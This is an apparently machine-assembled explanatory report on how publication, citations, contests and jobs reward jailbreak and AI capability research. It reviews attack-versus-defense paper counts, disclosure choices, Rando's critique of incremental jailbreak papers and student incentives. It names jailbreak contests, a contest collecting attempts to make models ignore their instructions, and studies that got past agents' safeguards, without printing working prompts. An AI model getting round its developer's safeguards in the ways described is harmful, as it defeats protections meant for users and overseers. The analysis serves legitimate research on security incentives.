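# Publication and credit incentives for jailbreak and AI capability demonstrations

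## How attack and capability research earns credit

Researchers check the safety of AI systems by trying to make them fail. Some look for inputs that get a chatbot to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Others test whether a system can carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network. Publishing this work can warn developers and users of a weakness, but it can also show others how to exploit it. It can bring its authors citations, press coverage, places on public rankings, money and jobs. It is unclear how much those rewards shape what researchers study and how much they release. The question matters most for students and independent researchers, who still have careers to build.

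### Terms

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it or set it up to refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. For example, if a school sets up a homework assistant to give hints but never final answers, an input that gets a final answer out of it is a jailbreak, though a harmless one.

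A capability demonstration is a study showing that an AI system can perform a task with serious potential for harm. For example, researchers might show that an AI agent (a language model with software tools that let it act on its own) can break into a practice computer built with known flaws. The test harms nobody, but the same agent might work on a real computer. Some of these studies also involve a jailbreak. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers that present AI agents for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. In nine of them, the researchers got around the model's safeguards to make the agent work.

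An attack paper mainly contributes a way to make a system fail, such as an input that makes a homework assistant fail. A defense paper mainly contributes a way to prevent, detect or limit such failures, such as a filter that catches those inputs. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorts the literature this way and leaves surveys, datasets and benchmarks out of both groups. Many papers do some of each, and Zhang labels those by whichever part dominates, which leaves room for judgment.

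Attack papers usually report an attack success rate: the share of attempts, on a fixed set of harmful requests, that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a second language model or a simple program that looks for certain words. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply a notation for the parts. Write P₁ to Pₙ for the requests, τ for the change that the jailbreak makes to a request, L for the system under test, and J for the judge, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. With one attempt per request,

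attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ).

If the homework assistant gives away 65 answers on 100 problems, the rate is 65%. Comparing that with a rival method's 40% is valid only if both teams measured the same thing, and often they did not. One team may take a single response per request while another takes many and sends only the best to the judge. A judge can also apply a precise rule that measures nothing of interest, such as one imagined by Chouldechova and colleagues that looks for the word "hibiscus". These problems matter for credit because researchers routinely use these rates to argue that a new attack beats older ones.

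Artifacts are the code, prompts, data and model outputs that authors release with a paper. For the homework assistant, they would include the 100 problems, the inputs, the assistant's replies and the judge's verdicts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that jailbreak researchers have hesitated to release artifacts because of possible misuse, but argues for releasing them because developers can use them to train models to resist the attacks.

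### How credit works in computer science

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where a committee of other researchers reviews each submission. The best-known conferences reject most submissions. Many authors post a preprint before the committee decides. A preprint is a manuscript on a public server, which does only basic screening and puts it online within days. The date stamp settles priority, or credit for reporting a result first.

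Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction about posting papers early. Their motives included career goals and fear of being beaten to a result. One doctoral student recalled spending a year on a good problem, and said that researchers now have to "look for some low-hanging fruit" or give up on fast-moving topics. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common early posting is, but *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors had posted over a quarter of submissions to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning before the deadline, and over half before they saw their reviews. In a field this fast, a researcher who tells a developer about a weakness and then waits to publish may lose priority to someone who does not wait.

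Conference reviewers look for novelty. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading venue, asked its reviewers in 2022 and 2023 to rate each submission's novelty and significance. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) reports that when all the reviewers rated a paper low in novelty, the conference essentially always rejected it. This does not isolate the effect of novelty, because better papers also tend to be more novel. But the written reviews also suggest that novelty matters. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) quotes ICLR's 2026 reviews, in which one reviewer praises a "completely new, critical, and timely research problem" and another faults a submission as a "procedural integration of existing components".

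Zhang argues that attack papers meet this standard more easily than defense papers do. Each new model or interface gives researchers something new to break, and one new failure can be enough for a paper. A defense paper has to show that the method still works once attackers adapt to it.

After publication, a paper earns credit when other researchers cite it, download its code, or compare their own method with it on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks methods by score. *JailbreakBench* (2024) keeps such a leaderboard for both jailbreaks and defenses. Its designers made the test cheap enough to run through cloud services, without specialized hardware, so a student with a small budget can compete for a place.

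The best evidence that usable code goes with citations comes from *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The study tried to run the available code for 31 language model safety benchmarks and compared the results with how heavily other researchers cited each one. Benchmarks whose code ran without changes had a higher citation density (p = 0.004). Code that needed fixing showed no such association, and neither did formal measures of code quality. Benchmarks with more prominent authors also had more citations. Only 6% of the benchmarks included any ethical guidance, and some repositories made successful jailbreak responses public without a warning.

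Papers and citations affect researchers' careers. Zhou and colleagues describe preprints as dated records of productivity that researchers show when they apply for jobs, promotion and grants. One interviewee, about to start as an assistant professor, linked posting papers to annual reviews and tenure.

The role of publications in doctoral admissions is less clear. A mathematician who has supervised seven summer projects for undergraduates writes in *Using Large Language Models as a Co-Author in Undergraduate Quantum Group Research* (2026) that applicants are increasingly expected to have publications. In astronomy, however, 83% of the programs that responded to a survey for the *AAS Graduate Admissions Task Force* (2025) said that most of the students they admit have no refereed paper, even though applicants increasingly believe they need one. Neither source covers computer science, where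 the numbers may differ. But the belief that publications are necessary can push students to publish early even where admissions committees do not require it.

### Researchers outside institutions

Universities and companies pay their researchers whether or not a particular result is published, and colleagues can vouch for work that outsiders never see. Independent researchers usually have no salary for the work and no such colleagues, so their main credential is public work. A private report to a developer may protect more people than a preprint, but unless the developer publicly acknowledges it, the researcher has little to show a future employer.

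Reporting a problem can also be harder for outside researchers. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of nonexistent software packages that language models recommend to programmers, describes an attempt to warn the registries where programmers get their packages. The security mailbox of one large registry, npm, no longer took external reports, and its support portal sent people to a bounty program that did not suit academic work.

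Independent researchers also lack the ethics boards that universities have, though this matters less for attack research because those boards mainly review research on human subjects. Happe and Cito point out that an attack on an isolated test system, with no human participants, typically triggers no review. They found nine papers in their sample for which a review looked appropriate, and none reported one.

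Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, add that most researchers who probe language technology have no mandate from the organizations behind it and no direct accountability to the people a breach would hurt. They compare these researchers to "gray hat" hackers, who break into systems without permission but do so to improve security. The comparison also fits many salaried academics. Independent researchers differ from them mostly in their finances and their need for results they can show.

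### Four disclosure choices

A researcher with a finding has four broad options, which differ in what they give readers, developers and people who would misuse the finding.

| Choice | What the researcher does | Readers get | Developers get | Misusers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Publishes the finding with everything needed to repeat it | The means to check the result and build on it | Exact details, but no head start | A working method, possibly before any fix |
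| Coordinated disclosure | Tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay | The finding, later | Time to fix the weakness | Little if the fix arrives in time, a working method if it does not |
| Restricted access | Publishes the finding but gives sensitive details only to vetted applicants | The result, with the details on trust | Details, if they qualify for access | A hint that a weakness exists |
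| No disclosure | Publishes nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the researcher reports privately | Nothing, unless they find it themselves |

The case for full disclosure is that defenders have little time. Lent and colleagues argue that published code saves defenders from rebuilding an attack before testing their own systems against it. Speed also helps attackers. Lent and colleagues cite a report by the security company Rapid7 that attackers had used more than half of a set of widely exploited weaknesses within a day of disclosure.

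Coordinated disclosure is the norm in conventional computer security, and it carries prestige. Companies pay bounties for reports, and public leaderboards rank the people who make them. Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found none that reported coordinated disclosure. Some of the researchers may have told developers without saying so, and many tested older or self-trained models, for which a warning would have been less useful. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) ties the decision about disclosure to whether the developer can fix a weakness before others exploit it.

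Maple and colleagues publish their benchmark's overall results for eight AI systems, but only authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine the attack prompts, templates and code, under controlled conditions. They restrict access to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training their models on the test material, which could raise scores without making the models any safer. As a result, ordinary readers cannot repeat the test. Maple and colleagues also suggest timestamped submissions, which would establish a researcher's priority without making the attack public as a preprint does.

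With any of these choices, details that have been published are hard to make secret again. Earlier versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* included a top-ten table of risky package names. Its author reported the risky names to the security team of PyPI, the main registry for Python software, in April 2026, and the current version prints none that an outsider could register, but the names in the earlier table are still public.

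### Three claims to test

The suspicion that rewards push researchers toward attacks and full disclosure combines three claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false.

One claim is that attack papers earn more credit than defense papers for the same effort. Zhang found 1.24 attack papers per defense paper in one body of literature, but such counts are weak evidence for or against the claim because they measure neither effort nor credit. Stronger evidence would compare acceptance rates, citations and job offers for attack and defense papers on the same topic, with some estimate of the work each paper took. If defense papers that took similar work did equally well, the claim would be wrong.

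Another claim is that releasing more detail earns more credit. The finding by Chu and colleagues on working code fits this claim only loosely. Researchers publish benchmarks for others to run, so working code may matter more for a benchmark than for an attack paper. A team with more resources might also produce both better code and more citable work. Working code is also different from dangerous detail, since researchers can release the program that scores responses and withhold the prompts that produced them. The best test would compare similar attack papers that released different amounts of detail. A withheld attack that still drew heavy citation and press coverage would count against the claim.

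The remaining claim, that researchers change what they release in response to rewards, is the hardest to show because it concerns their reasons. Of the 54 papers Happe and Cito reviewed, 21 released the agent's code, another six printed offensive prompts without it, four withheld or restricted the code on security grounds, and 23 did not mention availability. Most of these papers predate the ethics requirements that six security conferences set for 2026, so they provide a baseline for a later count, which could show whether release habits changed when the rules did. Attributing such a change to rewards would also require researchers' own accounts, since people release or withhold work out of habit or concern about harm too. Nine of the 15 academics whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed described preprinting as the norm in their community, and one had picked it up from her adviser without ever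 discussing it. Carlini writes that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys it.

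## A 2026 count of attack papers against defense papers

The figure of 1.24 attack papers per defense paper comes from a position paper that Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University posted in May 2026. Zhang argues that researchers get too little credit for defense work and offers the count as evidence. But the ratio changes a good deal depending on which papers are counted.

### How Zhang counted

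The count starts from 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, long reviews that organize what researchers know about a fairly mature topic. Most came from leading security conferences. Zhang labeled each work they cited as attack, defense or other, based on its title and the review's description of it, and used the abstract if those left doubt. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers.

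Some of the labels are debatable. One of the 16 reviews covers tools that people use to keep facial recognition systems from identifying them. Zhang counts these tools as attacks because they work by making a system fail, though the people who use them would probably call them a defense. Counting the 48 attack papers that this review cites as defense papers would lower the ratio of attack to defense papers across the 16 reviews from 1.40 to 1.21, before removing duplicates. Zhang does not report how many people assigned labels or how often they agreed.

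Zhang then added surveys on subjects from deepfakes to speech recognition, and counted the attack and defense papers on each survey's topic. The text gives 21 surveys, but the appendix lists 24, three of them without an attack count. Zhang computed ratios for 15 surveys, with a mean of 2.15.

A mean of ratios tends to overstate the attack side. If one survey cites 40 attack papers and 10 defense papers, and another cites 10 and 40, their ratios of 4 and 0.25 average 2.13, even though together they cite 50 of each. Pooling the papers in Zhang's 15 surveys gives 627 attack papers and 374 defense papers, a ratio of 1.68. The appendix also lists a survey of machine unlearning (methods for making a model forget part of its training data) that cites 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers, but Zhang gives no ratio for it. Including that survey lowers the pooled ratio to 1.45.

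Two 2026 surveys of jailbreaks and their defenses in Zhang's appendix have very different ratios, 0.81 for Knowlton and colleagues and 5.13 for Hakim and colleagues. Each survey covers a small selection of the literature. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attacks on language models, puts the number of papers on language model security above 10,000, while hand-compiled surveys cover only 50 to 150 each.

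### Two lopsided reviews

Two of the 16 systematization papers in Zhang's table have a large effect on the result. Anyone can check how much each paper matters because the table gives each one's counts before the removal of duplicates.

| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defense papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
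| Without the review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

A black-box attack comes from someone who can use a system but cannot see inside it. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) collected such attacks on image classifiers in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*. They searched conference proceedings for words that included "attack" and "black-box", followed the references, and found 164 attacks. For this review, Zhang counted 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, which is about what a search for attacks should produce.

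The other review, *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), has the opposite imbalance for a similar reason. It surveys a kind of defense, methods for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. Its reference list has 162 defense papers and 19 attack papers.

Zhang recognizes the pattern but applies it only to reviews that lean toward defense, explaining that their topic is a defensive method. When a review leans toward attacks, Zhang infers that researchers in that area concentrate on attacks and leave defenses for later. But a review of an attack class will cite mostly attacks whether or not researchers do this.

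Most of the reviews still cite more attack papers than defense papers. Zhang writes that 11 of the 16 do, but the table shows 12. The median ratio of attack to defense papers is about 1.8, and one extreme review cannot move a median far. The broadest review, a 2018 overview of security and privacy in machine learning by Papernot and colleagues, also has a ratio of 1.8. However, the sample is too uneven to estimate how far the wider literature leans toward attacks.

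Attack and defense records are nearly equal in number in a newer field, the security of robots that run on large AI models. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists 58 attack records and 61 defense records as of August 2026. That balance also depends on which records are included. Of those that deal directly with such models in robots, 50 are attacks and 36 are defenses. Most of the other defenses come from neighboring areas, such as autonomous driving, or use methods that could carry over to robots. Liu and colleagues warn that paper counts measure research attention, not the likelihood of real-world attacks.

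### Security conferences and machine learning conferences

Zhang also recorded where each cited paper had appeared. Security venues had 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, a ratio of 2.10. AI venues had 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12. The individual conferences differ much more:

| Field | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security 3.50, IEEE S&P 3.00, NDSS 2.33, CCS 1.95 |
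| Machine learning and general AI | ICLR 0.95, ICML 0.84, NeurIPS 0.82, AAAI 0.71 |
| Computer vision | ECCV 17.00, ICCV 10.00, CVPR 4.64 |

The machine learning conferences publish more defense papers than attack papers. This would be hard to explain if rewards pushed researchers toward attacks everywhere, because a paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR is about as valuable to a young machine learning researcher as any publication. Zhang concludes that publication norms differ between communities and that security research favors attacks.

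The two lopsided reviews distort these figures too. The first 60 references in the certified robustness review include 21 defense papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and three from the four security conferences. The search for attacks in the black-box review covered the three vision conferences, which is probably much of the reason their ratios are so extreme.

Counting papers directly from the proceedings avoids this problem. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) counted three years of papers at six leading vision and machine learning venues and found more than 400 on fooling or protecting image models. About 74% of those at the machine learning venues dealt with defense, compared with 40% at the vision venues. Even if all the remaining papers at the vision venues were attack papers, there would be only 1.5 attack papers per defense paper, far below the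 ratios Zhang gives for vision conferences. The count is five years old and predates most work on chatbots, but it supports Zhang's finding that machine learning conferences lean toward defense.

Authors also choose where to submit. *Landseer* (2026), a study of how defenses for machine learning models work together, selected 54 works, of which 28 came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and seven from the four security conferences. The selection is not a random sample, but if people who build defenses mostly submit to machine learning conferences, a security conference can publish few defense papers even if its reviewers are not biased against them.

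### Proposed causes

Zhang suggests six reasons why attack papers might outnumber defense papers. Zhang illustrates them with examples from the reviews but measures none of them.

An attack paper can be novel without a new technique if it applies a known one to a new system or tests a system under new conditions. Zhang's example is research on membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) counted at least ten new methods in 2024. Javier Rando made a similar complaint about incremental jailbreak papers in 2025.

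The standard of evaluation may matter more. An attack needs only one input that causes a failure, while a defense must stop every input of a given kind, so a single counterexample refutes it. For example, a researcher who gets one answer out of the homework assistant that should give hints but never answers has shown that it can fail. A researcher who builds a filter for it has to show that the filter stops inputs nobody has written yet and still lets the hints through.

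The contrast is less stark in practice. Jailbreak papers usually report a success rate over many requests, and a defense paper can limit its claim to the attacks it tested. But there is good evidence that the field has accepted weak tests of attacks. Meeus and colleagues examined six datasets used to test membership inference. The texts from inside and outside the training data differed so much in wording that a simple program with no access to the model could often tell them apart better than the published attacks could. Two papers that established this kind of test, one of them by Meeus and coauthors, had appeared at ICLR and USENIX Security. Suya and colleagues found that some black-box attacks had beaten older ones only because the older ones had less information. Given the same information, the older attacks often did as well or better.

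*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on fooling machine learning models, describes the same double standard: researchers have learned to be skeptical of new defenses but have been "more relaxed" in evaluating attacks. The skepticism has a basis, since Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around seven of nine defenses that ICLR had accepted that year. Any stricter standard for defenses had not kept those seven out of the conference.

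Zhang's third cause is that attack papers are easier to present. Readers see at once why a flaw in a trusted system matters. Defense researchers have to explain what their method protects against and under which assumptions, and a later attack may overturn their result. Some defenses also weaken other protections, as Duddu and colleagues found in one of the 16 reviews, so a careful reviewer may ask for more tests.

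The appeal of a simple story predates chatbots. In a 2012 column for Communications of the ACM, David Basin and Srdjan Capkun wrote that "Fear sells!" and that headlines help conference attendance, readership and tenure cases. They thought most attacks would be newsworthy but not worth publishing as research, and admitted that they had benefited from the community's willingness to accept such papers. By contrast, *Thoughts on Offensive Security Research*, a 2017 blog post by a security researcher, reports a distaste for attack papers among computer architecture and systems researchers, some of whom considered attacks brutish and unconstructive. The author based this on conversations with a few colleagues, which the post calls a "statistically insignificant sample".

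Prestige may also last longer for attacks. Zhang argues that researchers treat a new weakness as a lasting discovery about how AI systems behave, even after the particular attack stops working, but expect a defense to hold only until someone breaks it. Certified robustness shows why defenses can look provisional, because its guarantees are hard to extend to harder problems. According to Li, Xie and Li, by August 2022 the best methods could guarantee correct answers on more than 93% of test images of handwritten digits, even if the images were altered within set limits. On a standard set of small color photographs, the figure was about 40%, and the alterations allowed were much smaller. Zhang offers no data on whether the inventors of attacks keep their reputations longer than the inventors of defenses.

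A more concrete explanation is that defenses can take more resources than attacks. Horváth and colleagues, in another of the 16 reviews, describe how researchers can copy a neural network from a device by taking physical measurements in a laboratory. A university group can do this with fairly accessible equipment, but protecting the device may mean redesigning its hardware, which usually requires the manufacturer. The difference in resources is probably smaller for jailbreaks, since academics can build and test a software filter, though they still cannot install it in a company's product.

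The last cause, unpublished industry defenses, would make the count misleading, because the public literature would lean toward attacks even if companies did a lot of defensive work. Companies have little reason to publish how they protect their products. Nayan and colleagues reviewed attacks that copy models from phones and other devices, and were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds. Zhang points out that such defenses may exist in private. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of models that work through a problem before answering, concedes that published papers may miss safety research inside the companies that build these models.

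### From a count to an incentive

Zhang infers from the imbalance that the field rewards attack work too much, but the count lacks information needed to support that inference, including acceptance rates. If a security conference received 300 attack papers and 100 defense papers and accepted a quarter of each, it would publish 75 attack papers and 25 defense papers. That ratio of 3.00 is the same as Zhang's figure for IEEE S&P, but the reviewers would have shown no preference. If they had instead favored defense, accepting 20% of the attack papers and 30% of the defense papers, the ratio would still be 2.00.

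The final count also leaves out how often each paper has been cited. In Zhang's figures, removing duplicates across the 16 reviews took out 143 attack entries but only 45 defense entries, which may mean that attack papers are cited more widely. But shared subject matter may explain much of this overlap, because two of the reviews cover nearly the same subject, the leakage of training data when several parties train a model together, and both cite mostly attacks.

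Differences in effort could also affect the count. If an attack paper takes six months and a defense paper takes a year, equal numbers of researchers on each side will produce twice as many attack papers as defense papers. A student who needs publications soon would then have good reason to prefer attacks, even if each defense paper earned more credit. This is the most plausible version of Zhang's claim, and it fits the arguments about novelty and cost. Testing it would require data on how long each kind of project takes, which Zhang does not have.

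Zhang acknowledges in the paper's limitations section that the count reflects how review authors represent the field and does not directly measure the field's output, and suggests classifying papers from a large bibliographic database instead. That would fix the sampling but still leave acceptance rates and effort unknown.

### Whether the imbalance is a problem

Zhang supports the call for more defense work and replies to two objections to it, but does not want fewer attack papers or equal numbers of attack and defense papers.

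An attack-heavy literature may be what the field needs. Engineers cannot protect a system until they know how it fails, and a defense built too early may guard against the wrong threat. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people thought. Du and colleagues, in one of the two reviews on leaked training data, found some attacks weaker than earlier papers had suggested. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), which deals with attacks on anonymized data, recommends that conference committees accept a novel attack even if the risk looks low, because a harmless attack today may inspire a dangerous one later, and because researchers should have more incentive to find weaknesses than criminals do.

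Zhang replies that some areas, such as membership inference and model copying, have had years of attack research, so one more attack there may be worth less than a better defense. Zhang adds that if the gap between attack and defense papers only reflected an early stage of the field, it should have narrowed as the field matured. In the count, attack papers began to outnumber defense papers around 2016, and the gap was largest in 2021.

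The point about mature areas is persuasive. The trend is weaker evidence, because it comes from the same reference lists. The black-box review alone supplied 172 attack papers, and its search ran from 2014 to 2023. The gap also narrows after 2022, probably because new papers take time to reach reviews, as Zhang says, so the count cannot show what has happened since chatbots became widespread. The argument for continued attack research is stronger for jailbreaks, where developers keep releasing new kinds of systems, than for older image classifiers. Zhang accepts that some subfields may still need mostly attacks.

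The other objection is that the field has enough defenses but too few people deploying them. A published defense may slow a product down, make it less accurate or require new hardware, and another paper would not change that. Zhang largely agrees, and widens the proposal to include engineering, maintaining benchmarks, secure hardware and better ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang also argues that defenses need public study, because other researchers cannot check or improve a method that a company keeps secret.

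Much of this additional work would not count as a defense paper. Someone who maintains a benchmark or adapts a published filter for a real product may have nothing novel to submit to a conference, so a higher acceptance rate for defense papers would not help them. Zhang proposes no intervention for either kind of work and leaves the design of better incentives as an open question. Others have made specific proposals for publication rules, bounties, prizes and grants.

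## Javier Rando's 2025 appeal to stop writing incremental jailbreak papers

Javier Rando of ETH Zurich asked for fewer jailbreak papers a year before Zhang called for more defense work. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a blog post in the 2025 ICLR program, he complains that academics compete for slightly higher attack success rates and learn little about why models fail. He advises researchers to avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. Students may still pursue them because a jailbreak project can be one of the quicker ways to get a first result.

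### What Rando objects to

Rando sees jailbreaks as tools for testing safeguards. The earliest ones showed that changes to an input could defeat a model's training to refuse. Later work automated the search for such inputs and found that some also worked on other models. He considers those papers important because they introduced new approaches. Most papers since then, he thinks, exploit a well-known weakness a little better.

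If researchers already know a kind of input that gets final answers out of the homework assistant 65% of the time, a rewording that raises the rate to 70% exploits the same weakness. Discovering that the assistant sometimes failed to follow its rules when pupils spoke to it aloud would reveal a new weakness, even if the success rate were lower.

Rando criticizes the jailbreak literature by comparing it to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed for years to identify the contents of photographs with the fewest errors. The comparison is too favorable to jailbreak papers in one respect. ImageNet teams all used the same pictures and the same definition of a correct answer, so even small improvements were meaningful. Jailbreak papers often lack that common basis, and *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes how the resulting differences add bias and noise.

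He also says that a jailbreak paper at a main conference should break a model or defense that someone claims is robust, using requests that the system's own policy forbids. Breaking a model that nobody trained to refuse teaches researchers little about other models. The paper should not present a variation on a known weakness, such as a slightly changed version of an attack the developer has blocked, because researchers already know that blocking an attack this way leaves the underlying weakness in place. He wants researchers to explore new threats in new kinds of systems, such as models that take images or act as agents.

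The last of these is hard to apply. Developers release new products all the time, and a known attack on a new product can look like either a new threat or an old weakness. Zhang lists papers on such attacks among the easy routes to novelty, and a lenient reviewer could use Rando's test to accept many of them.

A jailbreak paper can pass these tests and earn a lot of credit. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) jailbroke leading models that developers had trained for safety. The commercial service Paper Digest ranked it the tenth most influential paper of ICLR 2025, the conference that hosted Rando's post. The ranking is evidence that a prominent jailbreak paper can do very well, but it doesn't show how much credit the many variants that Rando complains about receive.

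### The buffer-overflow comparison

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando offers research on buffer overflows, an older security problem, as a model. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold, which can let an attacker take control of the computer. Rando writes that after the famous article "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", researchers did not produce hundreds of papers on yet another overflow attack, and that the contributions that mattered were defenses against overflows and new ways of exploiting them.

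The dates fit his account. The article appeared in 1996, a security researcher described a major new form of exploitation in 1997, and a well-known defense followed at USENIX Security in 1998. But Rando doesn't count the papers, so his claim about what researchers did not write rests only on his recollection.

Rando doesn't mention that people kept finding ordinary overflows in particular programs for decades. They reported them on mailing lists, in companies' security notices and, from 1999, in a public catalog of numbered vulnerabilities, and could often get credit this way without writing a paper. Conferences could be selective because people could publish routine findings elsewhere. Jailbreaks have no equally established catalog, so a student who finds a variant has more reason to turn it into a paper. The precedent supports Rando's view of what conferences should publish, but suggests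 that asking people to stop writing papers will work better if they can get recognition in other ways.

The 1996 article came out in *Phrack*, a hacker magazine, and the 1997 attack was posted to a mailing list. Outsiders could build a reputation in that field without going through academic reviewers.

### Why a student picks a jailbreak

Alex Albert was a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington when he started Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. On March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he announced on Twitter that he had helped create the first jailbreak for the new ChatGPT. In *Report #5* of his newsletter, Albert (2023) wrote that the post had drawn over 1.4 million views and reached fourth place on Hacker News, a site popular among programmers. The newsletter gained 1,304 subscribers that week.

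Albert used a product that was open to any paying customer. Contests make access even easier. The security company Gray Swan offered participants in a 2024 contest a chat window with 25 unnamed models, according to its notice, *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*. Outside contests, OpenAI encouraged people to test its models but could warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking its rules, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*.

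The evidence that jailbreak research needs little computing power is weaker. Typing prompts into a chat window takes almost none, but some automated attacks run a model many times on the researcher's own hardware. The broader claim that jailbreak research as a whole takes few resources is mostly opinion.

A jailbreak project can also be short. Peluche, in *Deck of Many Prompts*, describes a jailbreaking tool built in four weeks for an online course on AI alignment, where it won a prize. Peluche chose the project because it was "fun to bypass protections", useful for security and a way to learn how models work. Sander Schulhoff, an undergraduate, led HackAPrompt, a contest that collected over 600,000 attempts to make models ignore their instructions. That project took much longer, about a year from planning to acceptance at a leading conference on language technology, according to Learn Prompting's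 *You Can’t Patch a (neural) Brain* (2023). The paper won an award there, and Schulhoff says in the University of Maryland's *Computer Science Major Sander Schulhoff’s Paper Accepted into EMNLP 2023* that it was his first conference paper as first author.

Mentoring programs favor short projects of every kind. SPAR (2025), which pairs beginners with experienced AI safety researchers, presented more than 40 projects that participants had developed over three months. It said leading conferences had accepted some of that round's work. MATS, a similar program, runs for 12 weeks with an optional extension. A defense that needs nine months of testing fits badly into either schedule.

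A single score helps beginners because they can see whether an attempt improved on the last one without asking a supervisor. The 2024 contest ranked participants by how many models they jailbroke and used time to break ties. A defense is harder to score because a filter that stops more attacks may also refuse more harmless requests.

New models give jailbreakers new targets. Metz reported that a prompt that had worked on the original ChatGPT worked only occasionally on GPT-4. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told her that some jailbreaks would stop working as companies changed their models "and new ones will be found". Albert's post no doubt drew such a large audience partly because GPT-4 had come out two days earlier.

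Some people known for jailbreaks have found jobs in the AI industry. In *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* (2023), Albert announced that he had joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in June 2023. He did not say that his jailbreaks got him the job, and he had also built a following as a writer on prompts. According to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Alex Albert*, he now leads Claude Relations there. Gray Swan links jailbreaking to jobs more directly. In *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, Dziemian (2024) promised winners priority consideration for jobs and internships, and Gray Swan (2025) said it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from among its contestants. It made that claim in an advertisement for more contests, and readers can't calculate the odds of being hired without the number of contestants.

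Students can also enter the field through other kinds of work. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, and only one had "jailbreak" in its title. That project proposed using attacks to audit advanced models, which is close to what Rando thinks jailbreaks are for. A few others involved attacks, but most dealt with subjects such as model internals, biosecurity and regulation. *SPAR Spring 2026* invited undergraduates and required no research experience. The mentors wrote the list, so it reflects what they wanted to supervise more than what students would have chosen.

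Albert said he published the jailbreak so that others could build on it, because he thought a thousand amateurs would find more weaknesses than ten researchers in a laboratory. He called jailbreaks "flashy" and hoped they would draw more people into debates about AI. He had not told OpenAI first because he believed it knew about many such weaknesses, though he said he would privately report a flaw that exposed users' data. The collaborator he credited with the original idea had tried to contact OpenAI about it weeks earlier. Nothing in Albert's account suggests that the collaborator gained anything from this attempt, while the public post brought Albert an audience within hours.

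### Papers per year

The advantage of a short project is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose an attack project takes three months and conferences accept 40% of the resulting papers, while a defense project takes nine months and conferences accept 25%. For a student who works on one project at a time,

papers per year = (12 ÷ months per project) × acceptance rate.

The attack student can expect 1.6 papers a year and the defense student 0.33, a ratio of 4.8. Changing one input at a time shows where the gap comes from.

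| Invented case | Months per project | Acceptance rate | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 3 | 40% | 1.60 |
| Defense | 9 | 25% | 0.33 |
| Defense, accepted as often as attack | 9 | 40% | 0.53 |
| Defense, finished as fast as attack | 3 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Defense, never rejected | 9 | 100% | 1.33 |

Time matters most in this example, making a threefold difference, while the acceptance rate makes a 1.6-fold difference. Even if conferences accepted every defense paper, the defense student would publish less than the attack student. Allowing resubmission makes time matter even more, because it narrows the gap in acceptance but leaves the threefold difference in time. If both students could submit each paper up to three times without spending extra time, the attack student would publish 3.14 papers a year and the defense student 0.77.

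A student applying for doctoral programs may care less about the average than about having at least one paper. If decisions are independent and arrive immediately, four attack projects give an 87% chance of at least one acceptance in a year, compared with 25% for one defense project. Real decisions take months, so the defense student is even less likely to have a paper accepted in time.

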